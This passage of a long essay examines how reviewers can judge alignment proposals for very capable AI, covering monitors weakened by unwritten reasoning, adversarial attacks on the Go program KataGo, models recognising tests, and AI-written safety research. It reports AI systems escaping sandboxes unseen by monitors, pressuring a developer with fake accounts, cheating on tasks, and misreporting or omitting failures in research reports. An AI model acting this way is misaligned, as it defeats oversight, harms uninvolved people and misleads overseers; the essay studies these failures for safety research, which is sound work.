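Developers also can't rehearse Yudkowsky's "first critical try" without giving a system real power. They can stage a fake opportunity instead, but a system capable enough to use a real one may also be able to recognise the fake.

### Evidence from each new model

The usual reply, which Barak made about the many Bobs, is that capability grows in steps and each step gives evidence about the next. A proposal that has worked on ten generations deserves more trust than a proposal that has worked on one, and a failure rate that rises slowly gives people time to react. Kutasov and colleagues have a short record of this kind. Anthropic has used their training methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, though the researchers say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

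This reply works if the abilities that matter for the proposal also grow in small steps, but sometimes they don't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, the hardest problems earlier models solved this way would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes.

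Many proposals rely on a monitor, a person or program that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of trouble. A company might have tested its monitor on the earlier models, which could do only about six minutes' worth of a student's reasoning without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these figures, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

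AISI found a similar jump in another test. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. It also comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected the monitor to perform much better than it did.

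### Beating a superhuman Go program

Testing can also be falsely reassuring when the system hardly changes. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits" per move, and KataGo is superhuman at about 64.

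In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its defeats. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict each reply instead of assuming that KataGo would play well.

The attacker wins by setting a trap rather than by playing Go well. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring and loses it, and usually the game as well. The attacker won 97% of games against the 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and it could beat KataGo even at ten million.

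The research team's Go expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs. People can also easily teach a novice to defend against it, so a program this strong ought to be able to learn the defence.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer tried to train the program to handle such rings. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from handwritten positions that contained them. The patched program defended well against the original attacker, so a reviewer who tested it on that attack would have concluded that the patch worked.

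Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, instead trained new attackers against the patched program. One attacker found a trick unrelated to rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, in a position where KataGo then needs to capture one stone back. Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

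This gift is a strange mistake because KataGo trained under the repetition rule, its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, and the gift wouldn't help KataGo even without the rule. The attacker, trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

Another attacker won 65% of games against the same version with a variant of the earlier ring attack. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that used a larger, oblong ring and won more than half its games against the May 2024 version.

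For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final program beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. They then trained a fresh attacker that had not played any of the intermediate programs. It found another ring and won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program.

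| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, from a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
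| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

Not all of these percentages are comparable, because attackers generally win less often when KataGo searches more.

The third defence, a different type of neural network, did not stop ring attacks. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might be bad at recognising large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a professional-level Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and ring attacks still beat it. They now suspect that the problem comes from training by self-play. A program that only plays against itself may never face an opponent who exploits rings, so it settles on a way of judging groups that fails badly on them.

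### What a patch leaves behind

After nine rounds of the arms race, the program was losing only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained on. Those results would have looked excellent in a progress report, but they didn't measure how well the program handled a new attack, as the 81% did. The company in the medicine example could be misled in the same way if it tested its model only on kinds of harm it had already trained the model to avoid.

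Most of the new attacks closely resembled the old ring attack. Humans see only minor differences between the rings and can handle them all about equally easily. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings instead of learning that rings in general are dangerous. The gift attack is in one way more worrying, because nobody who studied the ring attack would have had much reason to look for it.

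When it used a lot of search, the program from the arms race was considerably harder to beat than the original. Like extra proof checkers, such defences probably help less against a superintelligence than against ordinary attackers.

The two tricks also behaved differently as KataGo searched more. The gift attack became much less effective, while ring attacks remained effective at 65,536 visits. A flaw in a weaker version of a system may disappear as the system improves or survive a large increase in strength, and the researchers had to test each attack to find out which.

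### A weaker player with better access

KataGo would easily beat the attackers at ordinary Go. They beat it because they had a frozen opponent, as many practice games as they could run, no penalty for losing, and a way to check what KataGo's network would do in any position. So the asymmetry between a system and those looking for its flaws depends on who can search and what they can see, as well as on intelligence.

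A reviewer who is less intelligent than a system may still find serious flaws in it by testing it before deployment. A company can freeze a model that is more capable than its staff, run thousands of copies, and use a specialised program to search for situations in which the model misbehaves. But the Go attackers always knew whether they had won. A program that searches for bad drug plans needs somebody to say which plans are bad, which is the same problem the doctors have.

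The system under review can also have these advantages. The medicine company's scoring program is fixed, like the frozen KataGo, so training could find its blind spots even if the model were no smarter than the doctors. The company could limit how many scores the model receives or keep replacing the scoring program, but training requires many scores, and each replacement would have blind spots too.

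### Training on the test and training on advice

Language models might generalise better than Go programs because they learn from a much wider range of material. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with three fictional tests in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time on average. The study used models that had finished the main part of their training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it.

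The obvious remedy, training on similar cases, only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. Claude generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI doesn't take the unethical option. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

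This kind of training cut the rate from 22% to 1% but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. From the test result alone, the company could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved when most of it remained. Anthropic saw something similar in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had been trained on such scenarios and hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

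The researchers had more success with examples that looked less like the test. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The AI has no tools and faces no temptation itself. Training on these examples matched the best result on the three tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the broader audit.

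Training on documents about the constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AIs also reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories were about ordinary situations such as an awkward conversation. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching a model why an action is right generalizes better than showing it the action. They say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

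The details of the procedure mattered a lot. Claude wrote each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. A reviewer who approved the general idea of "training on ethical advice" would have approved both versions.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how an AI should behave before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. As with the two reporters in the diamond vault, good behaviour on the training cases fits more than one set of aims.

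Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging than Kutasov and colleagues. Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over and some doesn't, but it suggests that training that doesn't carry over was still common seven months later.

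We can't infer much about superintelligence from either account. The experiments mostly show whether training carries over from one situation to another in the same model. For an alignment proposal to work, training must also carry over to a much more capable model. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. They write that methods that work now may become less effective as models improve, although they haven't seen this happen.

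### When a model suspects a test

All these tests rely on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. If it can detect a test, it may behave well only because it is being tested.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has bad aims. If it does, it misbehaves in 90% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the tests it does. A system with good aims always passes. If a system with bad aims would never recognise a test, a single pass lowers the chance of bad aims from 10% to about 1%. If it would recognise 95% of tests, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6%. More tests would help if the system failed to recognise a different few each time, but if it would recognise every test, no number of passes would give any evidence about its aims.

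Current models think about being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers the institute's pre-release tests of new models. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

The 96% includes every run in which the thought came up, whether or not the model decided that it was in a test or behaved differently as a result. It also comes from a single test of a pre-release version, so it doesn't show how often the model has such thoughts in ordinary use. A perfectly honest model might wonder whether it is being tested in every run without changing its behavior.

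cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this distinction the centre of a complaint. If a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicions do no harm. Claude's constitution asks for this, advising the model "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

Anthropic has a measure closer to behaviour. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this affected a real choice. A judge model found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A reviewer would want to know whether the model became more careful, or more reckless because it thought nothing was at stake.

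In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. It used fake accounts to press a software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models have behaved better in tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations can fit the same test scores, but a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested may behave worse after release.

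Bad results keep much more of their value as evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In July, the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation when it was pressing a real developer.

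## Reviewing a proposal that an AI has written

Leike's plan was for AI systems to do alignment research and for people to judge the results. AI systems already do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that invent training methods, run the experiments and write up the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A reviewer may therefore soon face an alignment proposal for which AI systems wrote all the text and ran all the supporting experiments.

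*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that an AI's alignment proposal could be convincing and badly wrong even if the AI was honest. The paper assumes that the AI isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, though it may still cut corners on a particular task. The paper also leaves out the case in which the research fails and everybody knows it, because the company can then decline to deploy the system.

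The plan they examine reaches superintelligence in small steps, much like nested scalable oversight, with each AI system helping people study whether its successor is safe. Each step ends in an overall safety assessment, a final estimate from all the evidence of how likely the successor is to be safe. If that likelihood is high enough, the company deploys the successor. The estimates also have to be accurate, so that about 99 in 100 of the systems given a 99% chance of being safe are safe. Since each new system will also do research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

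### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that they have a clear criterion of success and experts agree on the answer. Examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no such criterion, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

A fuzzy task can be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although the rule they use is hard to write down. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that people tend to make the same mistake and a second opinion doesn't help much. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and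 Einstein's work in 1905.

An overall safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this sort. One is to judge how much researchers can infer about alignment from a measurement. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence that has real power, so researchers measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test or the behaviour of a weaker model.

Suppose an AI researcher at the medicine company measures how quickly a compound disappears from patients' blood, and concludes that the body gets rid of it within a day. It repeats the measurement ten times and gets the same result. But the compound may have moved from the blood into the liver. Repeating the measurements would not reveal this, because they are all correct. Someone has to ask whether measuring the blood is enough to show that the compound has left the body.

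The other task is to combine many pieces of evidence into one number, which is harder than it sounds.

Human scientists are bad at these tasks too, and science has progressed anyway, because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works well in physics, where people can test most hypotheses, and less well in psychology. In alignment, people may discover that a safety assessment was overconfident only after they deploy a misaligned superintelligence. This applies Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try to the research instead of the system.

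### Ten good studies and one bad assumption

Suppose the AI researcher runs ten studies of the superintelligence and all ten look good. Each had a 90% chance of looking good if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. A reviewer who starts from even odds can triple the odds of safety for each study:

3¹⁰ = 59,049

The chance that the system is unsafe is then one in 59,050, or about 0.002%, and most people would be happy to deploy it.

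This calculation treats the studies as independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and that each study would then have a 90% chance of looking good whether the system was safe or not. The chances of getting ten good results are now:

If the system is safe: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

If the system is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

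Dividing 0.035 by the sum of the two gives about a 9% chance that the system is unsafe, more than 5,000 times the first estimate. If a false theory were certain to make every study look good, the chance would be about 19%. The only error in the ten studies may be the assumption they share, and a reviewer who checked each study's code and statistics would then find nothing wrong.

More studies of the same kind would hardly help. Five good results bring the chance down to 9.4%, five more bring it to 9.1%, and a thousand more would leave it there. One further study of the same quality that didn't depend on the theory would cut it to about 3%. Testing the theory itself until there was only a 1% chance that it was false would cut it to about 1%. So the reviewer should find out what the studies have in common before counting them.

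The 10% is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, especially for an assumption that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues add that studies can be connected in ways that comparing them two at a time doesn't reveal. For example, if you toss two coins and record each result and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing two gives you the third. The connections can also change suddenly. Ten studies might all be sound because today's model can't recognise a test, and all become worthless when its successor can.

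A company could ask an AI to pick out the few most important studies, which would leave the reviewer less evidence to combine. But the reviewer would then have to trust the AI's opinion about which studies matter, which is another fuzzy judgement.

### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Everything so far also applies to human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why a reviewer might do worse with an AI's research.

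Training an AI to win reviewers' approval can leave it with only the mistakes they miss. Suppose an AI tends to make 100 kinds of mistake, and reviewers notice 90 of them. If training on the reviewers' verdicts removes those 90, the AI makes far fewer mistakes, but reviewers catch none of the 10 kinds that remain. Human researchers also want their work approved, but they haven't been through a training process that adjusts their brains millions of times to win approval.

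An AI may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name. This takes seconds to fix once somebody notices it, but reviewers don't usually look for it because a human colleague wouldn't do it. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might also detect a test in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

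This reason is slightly in tension with the previous one. Reviewers are most likely to miss mistakes they would have made themselves, so some alien mistakes should stand out. But training the AI on approval would remove the conspicuous ones, leaving reviewers with alien mistakes that are hard to see.

AI research is also likely to be more correlated than human research, because copies of one model share the same weights and training. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods their agents proposed for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) used one basic approach, and 95% of those for power seeking used another. The agents had read the same literature survey and could see each other's results, so their shared training doesn't explain all of the similarity. Human entrants to the contest about the diamond in the vault also produced many versions of the same few ideas.

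The amount of research also makes a proposal harder to review. A safety assessment based on 1,000 studies has 499,500 pairs of studies that might share a weakness, and about 166 million groups of three. With so many studies to get through, reviewers will read each one less carefully.

Finally, an alignment solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns that the AI learned from enormous amounts of data. Even a careful human reviewer then couldn't find the error. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and the one that worsens most directly as the capability gap grows.

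### What goes wrong today

Current models already make some of these mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers could easily recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

Research reports can mislead more subtly, by omission. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for how slow its method was. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by luck. Fable 5's report mentioned this only in passing, and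 GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention it. Owen and Bye found little in the reports that was directly untrue, but the reports left out that the methods were old, useless or both.

An error can also be unintentional. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader of the finished report would have had to check the experiment's settings to discover that the limit had caused the failures.

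People can misjudge a whole project in the same way. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a project in which several AI agents worked on a problem and their score rose steadily. The human researcher first reported that all of them had done valuable work, but a closer look at individual agents showed, among other things, that one had stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Outside review isn't a reliable filter either. Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a team of AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and one paper passed review by both people and AI models. One recurring problem was that the agents declared success despite obvious failures.

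All this checking takes time, which may be the most practical objection to the plan. A commenter on *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* argues that telling good research from research that merely looks good takes so much expert labour that AI is unlikely to speed up alignment research more than threefold. The figure is a guess, but if an expert needs one hour to check work that would have taken three hours to do, the speedup can't exceed threefold, however fast and cheap the AI becomes.

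### Research that people can evaluate

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks a large part of alignment research is fairly easy to evaluate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he sorts research by how people can judge it. The easiest research to judge is meant to raise a number, such as a model's score on an honesty test. In what he calls normal science, people also ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data, and they can run another experiment if they disagree. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, no experiment or proof can settle a question, so people think and argue without ever seeing the answer. Progress in these two fields has been much less clear than in biology or physics.

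Carlsmith thinks most of the alignment experiments that companies run now look like normal science, so he expects people to be able to judge an AI that is about as good at this work as top human experts. He doesn't need them to judge a superintelligence's research at this stage. A company could then use an enormous amount of the AI's labour to improve the methods for judging everything else, for example by running thousands of experiments on which forms of debate help a weaker judge. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because drug companies and AI developers need reliable research too.

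He sees limits to this. Other industries can tolerate more mistakes, and they may solve the problem too late to help. Reviewers also usually have good reason to think that a human colleague was trying to get a paper right, and they may not have such a reason with an AI.

Carlsmith counts writing a safety case as partly conceptual research, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same task, so the two essays agree about which part is hardest. They differ about how much it matters early on. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, people could do most of the hard judging themselves for that step. Bowkis and colleagues are thinking mainly about later steps, when AI systems write the assessments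 and people evaluate them somewhat as a funding body evaluates a grant.

### AI agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence so far for Carlsmith's optimism. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the failure out of a small open model.

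Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitoring program compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes to train a model on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where the other agents could see it. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

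Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that one further benchmark existed.

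On that hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well in open-ended automated audits. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised only one didn't find methods that carried over.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five cost roughly $130 for that time, not counting the cost of training the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

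The contest favored the agents. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while the agents could try again after every score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a typical random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence that AI can supply promising methods for people to refine.

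They chose these failures partly because of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues. They used benchmarks that people had selected and validated in advance to judge whether a method worked, so nobody had to read 1,601 papers and form an opinion. People had already done the fuzzy part of the research, deciding what counts as deception and which tests measure it, before the agents started. The agents also had nothing to work on where no benchmark exists, as with the late liver damage that no doctor knows about.

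Even with these precautions, the monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had merely resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the methods that the study reports came from these 39 attempts.

In a smaller experiment, closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same audit score, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

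### When there is no score to improve

Epoch AI's tests suggest how much the agents' success depended on having a score. Its staff gave models tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand as they would a colleague's. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

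Chen's agents kept trying because a program scored each attempt, while Epoch's models had to judge when their work was good enough and stopped too early. An AI writing an overall safety assessment would have to judge its own work as Epoch's models did, since no program can score the assessment. If it also rates its own work above something better, a reviewer shouldn't put much weight on its opinion, or that of another copy of the same model, that the assessment is sound.

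These were ordinary office and research tasks, and the models are improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard in November, compared with 65% for the leading models in Epoch's October test. Also in October, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. If judgement is still what the models lack, a higher average will help a reviewer less.

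### Training an AI to judge better

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers need AI systems that do well on hard-to-judge tasks the first time. Training them on human approval won't achieve this, because on these tasks people approve of wrong answers. The paper discusses two alternatives.

One approach is to train an AI on a related task that people can judge, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI will only have learned to predict the results of bad tests. And to check whether the skill has carried over, people would have to judge the new experiment, which they couldn't do in the first place. A good theory of how training generalises would solve this,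 but researchers don't have one yet.

The other is scalable oversight, in which people judge small parts of a task and a procedure such as debate combines their verdicts. Some parts will still be fuzzy. For example, experts could easily disagree about how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to the system under review. Bowkis and colleagues also think that no existing procedure properly combines uncertain and correlated verdicts. In the example with ten studies, ten judges could each get their own study right, and a procedure that treated their verdicts as independent would still calculate a risk of 0.002% when the real figure was 9%.

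Safety engineers partly address this with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how conclusions depend on each other and on shared assumptions, with a probability for each connection. If someone had included the shared theory in such a diagram, the calculation would have given 9%. But the diagram will leave out any assumption that nobody has noticed.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check thoroughly. Another AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would score higher if its predictions were more accurate. That would make the reading manageable and leave fewer results to combine. But the new studies would be scored on agreement with the original research, so if a false assumption misled all the original studies, the new ones would score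 well by repeating the mistake.

Researchers can test these methods only on questions whose answers somebody already knows. They could ask laypeople assisted by AI to judge work that experts can already judge, or give an AI the early notes from a finished project that is too recent to be in its training data. They could also have one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them. The medicine company could practise on old drug trials, since doctors now know which of those compounds damaged the liver. It would learn how well its reviewers catch the kinds of harm that medicine has since discovered, but it would have to guess how well they catch other kinds.

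## Estimating the chance that a flaw remains

A reviewer can't count the flaws that nobody has found, but can sometimes estimate how many there are. Biologists have the same problem with wild animals. To estimate how many deer live in a forest, they catch some, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If most of the second group already have marks, the first group probably included most of the deer. This method is called capture-recapture, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's first use in software inspection to 1992.

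### Estimating from overlap

Suppose two teams of doctors review the medicine proposal separately. The first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 12 in common, so together they know about 20 + 15 − 12 = 23. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws there are, the total is:

15 ÷ 0.6 = 25

About two flaws therefore remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied such estimates as a way to decide whether to inspect a program again. They cite a literature review in which inspections caught 57% of defects on average.

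The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If the teams tend to look in different places, the estimate is too high. For example, each run of the OpenBSD search concentrated on a different file, so the runs would have found few of the same bugs, and the formula would have implied an enormous number of undiscovered ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem with two methods of tracing citations, by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author who cites a result one way has no need to cite it the other way.

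Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low, which is more dangerous for a reviewer. Suppose a proposal has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average each team finds 20 flaws, 16.4 of which the other team also finds, so together they find 23.6. The formula gives a total of 24.4, so the teams would conclude that less than one flaw remains. In fact about 16 remain, nearly all of them hard.

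*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six versions of the method on documents with known defects. Some versions allow for some defects being harder to find than others, but the estimates still tended to be too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the recommended version's estimates were typically 27% too low. A company using this method should therefore pay for at least four separate reviews.

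### Flaws that no team can see

Suppose the medicine proposal has ten more flaws, all involving biological mechanisms that no doctor knows about. Neither team finds any of them, so one team still reports 20 flaws and the other 15, with 12 in common. The estimate is still 25, but the true total is 35, and 12 flaws remain undetected instead of two.

Better statistics can't solve this, because the teams would report the same findings whether or not the ten extra flaws existed. More teams of doctors would only make the company more confident in the wrong total. Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws searchers like these would eventually find, so it leaves out any that only a superintelligence would find.

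AI reviewers can also miss the same flaw. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in models that predict outcomes such as whether a patient will die, and an AI auditor examined each model three times. All three runs noticed the reversed effect of age in one model, but none noticed the reversed effect of a visual symptom in another, which a fixed audit script did detect. Comparing the three runs would have given no hint of the flaw they all missed.

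A searcher can also miss whole categories of flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with a security company's scanning tool. The model found every SQL injection that the tool had found, but none of the tool's findings in four other categories, including insecure transport. The company chose its own tool as the standard, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. But two copies of the model would probably find nearly the same flaws in a program, and capture-recapture would then suggest that they had found almost all of them.

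Estimates based on the rate of discovery have the same limitation. *PROBE* (2026) collected 2,457 bugs from 20 software projects and used the rate at which people had fixed them to predict that people would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten years. This forecast is useful for planning, but it covers only bugs that human maintainers will fix, and the paper's main finding is that AI agents find different bugs.

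A third searcher with different abilities is therefore more useful than a third team of doctors. If an AI critic finds ten genuine flaws in the medicine proposal and six are new to both teams, the estimate of 25 must be too low, because it implied that only two flaws were left to find. If the critic finds nothing new, the company has gained evidence only about the kinds of flaws that critic could find.

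### A year without a failure

The company could also run the system for a long time and see whether anything goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence this justifies. They assume that failures happen at random at some constant rate, and that the observer starts with no idea what the rate is. If the system has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

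T ÷ (T + t)

After one year without a failure, the chance of getting through the next year without one is 50%, and the chance of getting through the next ten is about 9%. The company would need 99 years without a failure to be 99% confident about the next year.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason, not the test. A record of success with similar products helps less than people might expect. If the observer again starts with no opinion and a method has worked on all ten products so far, the chance that it will work on the next is 11/12. That leaves a 1/12 chance of failure, which is very high for a superintelligence. The calculation also holds only if the next product is like the others, and a much more capable system may not be.

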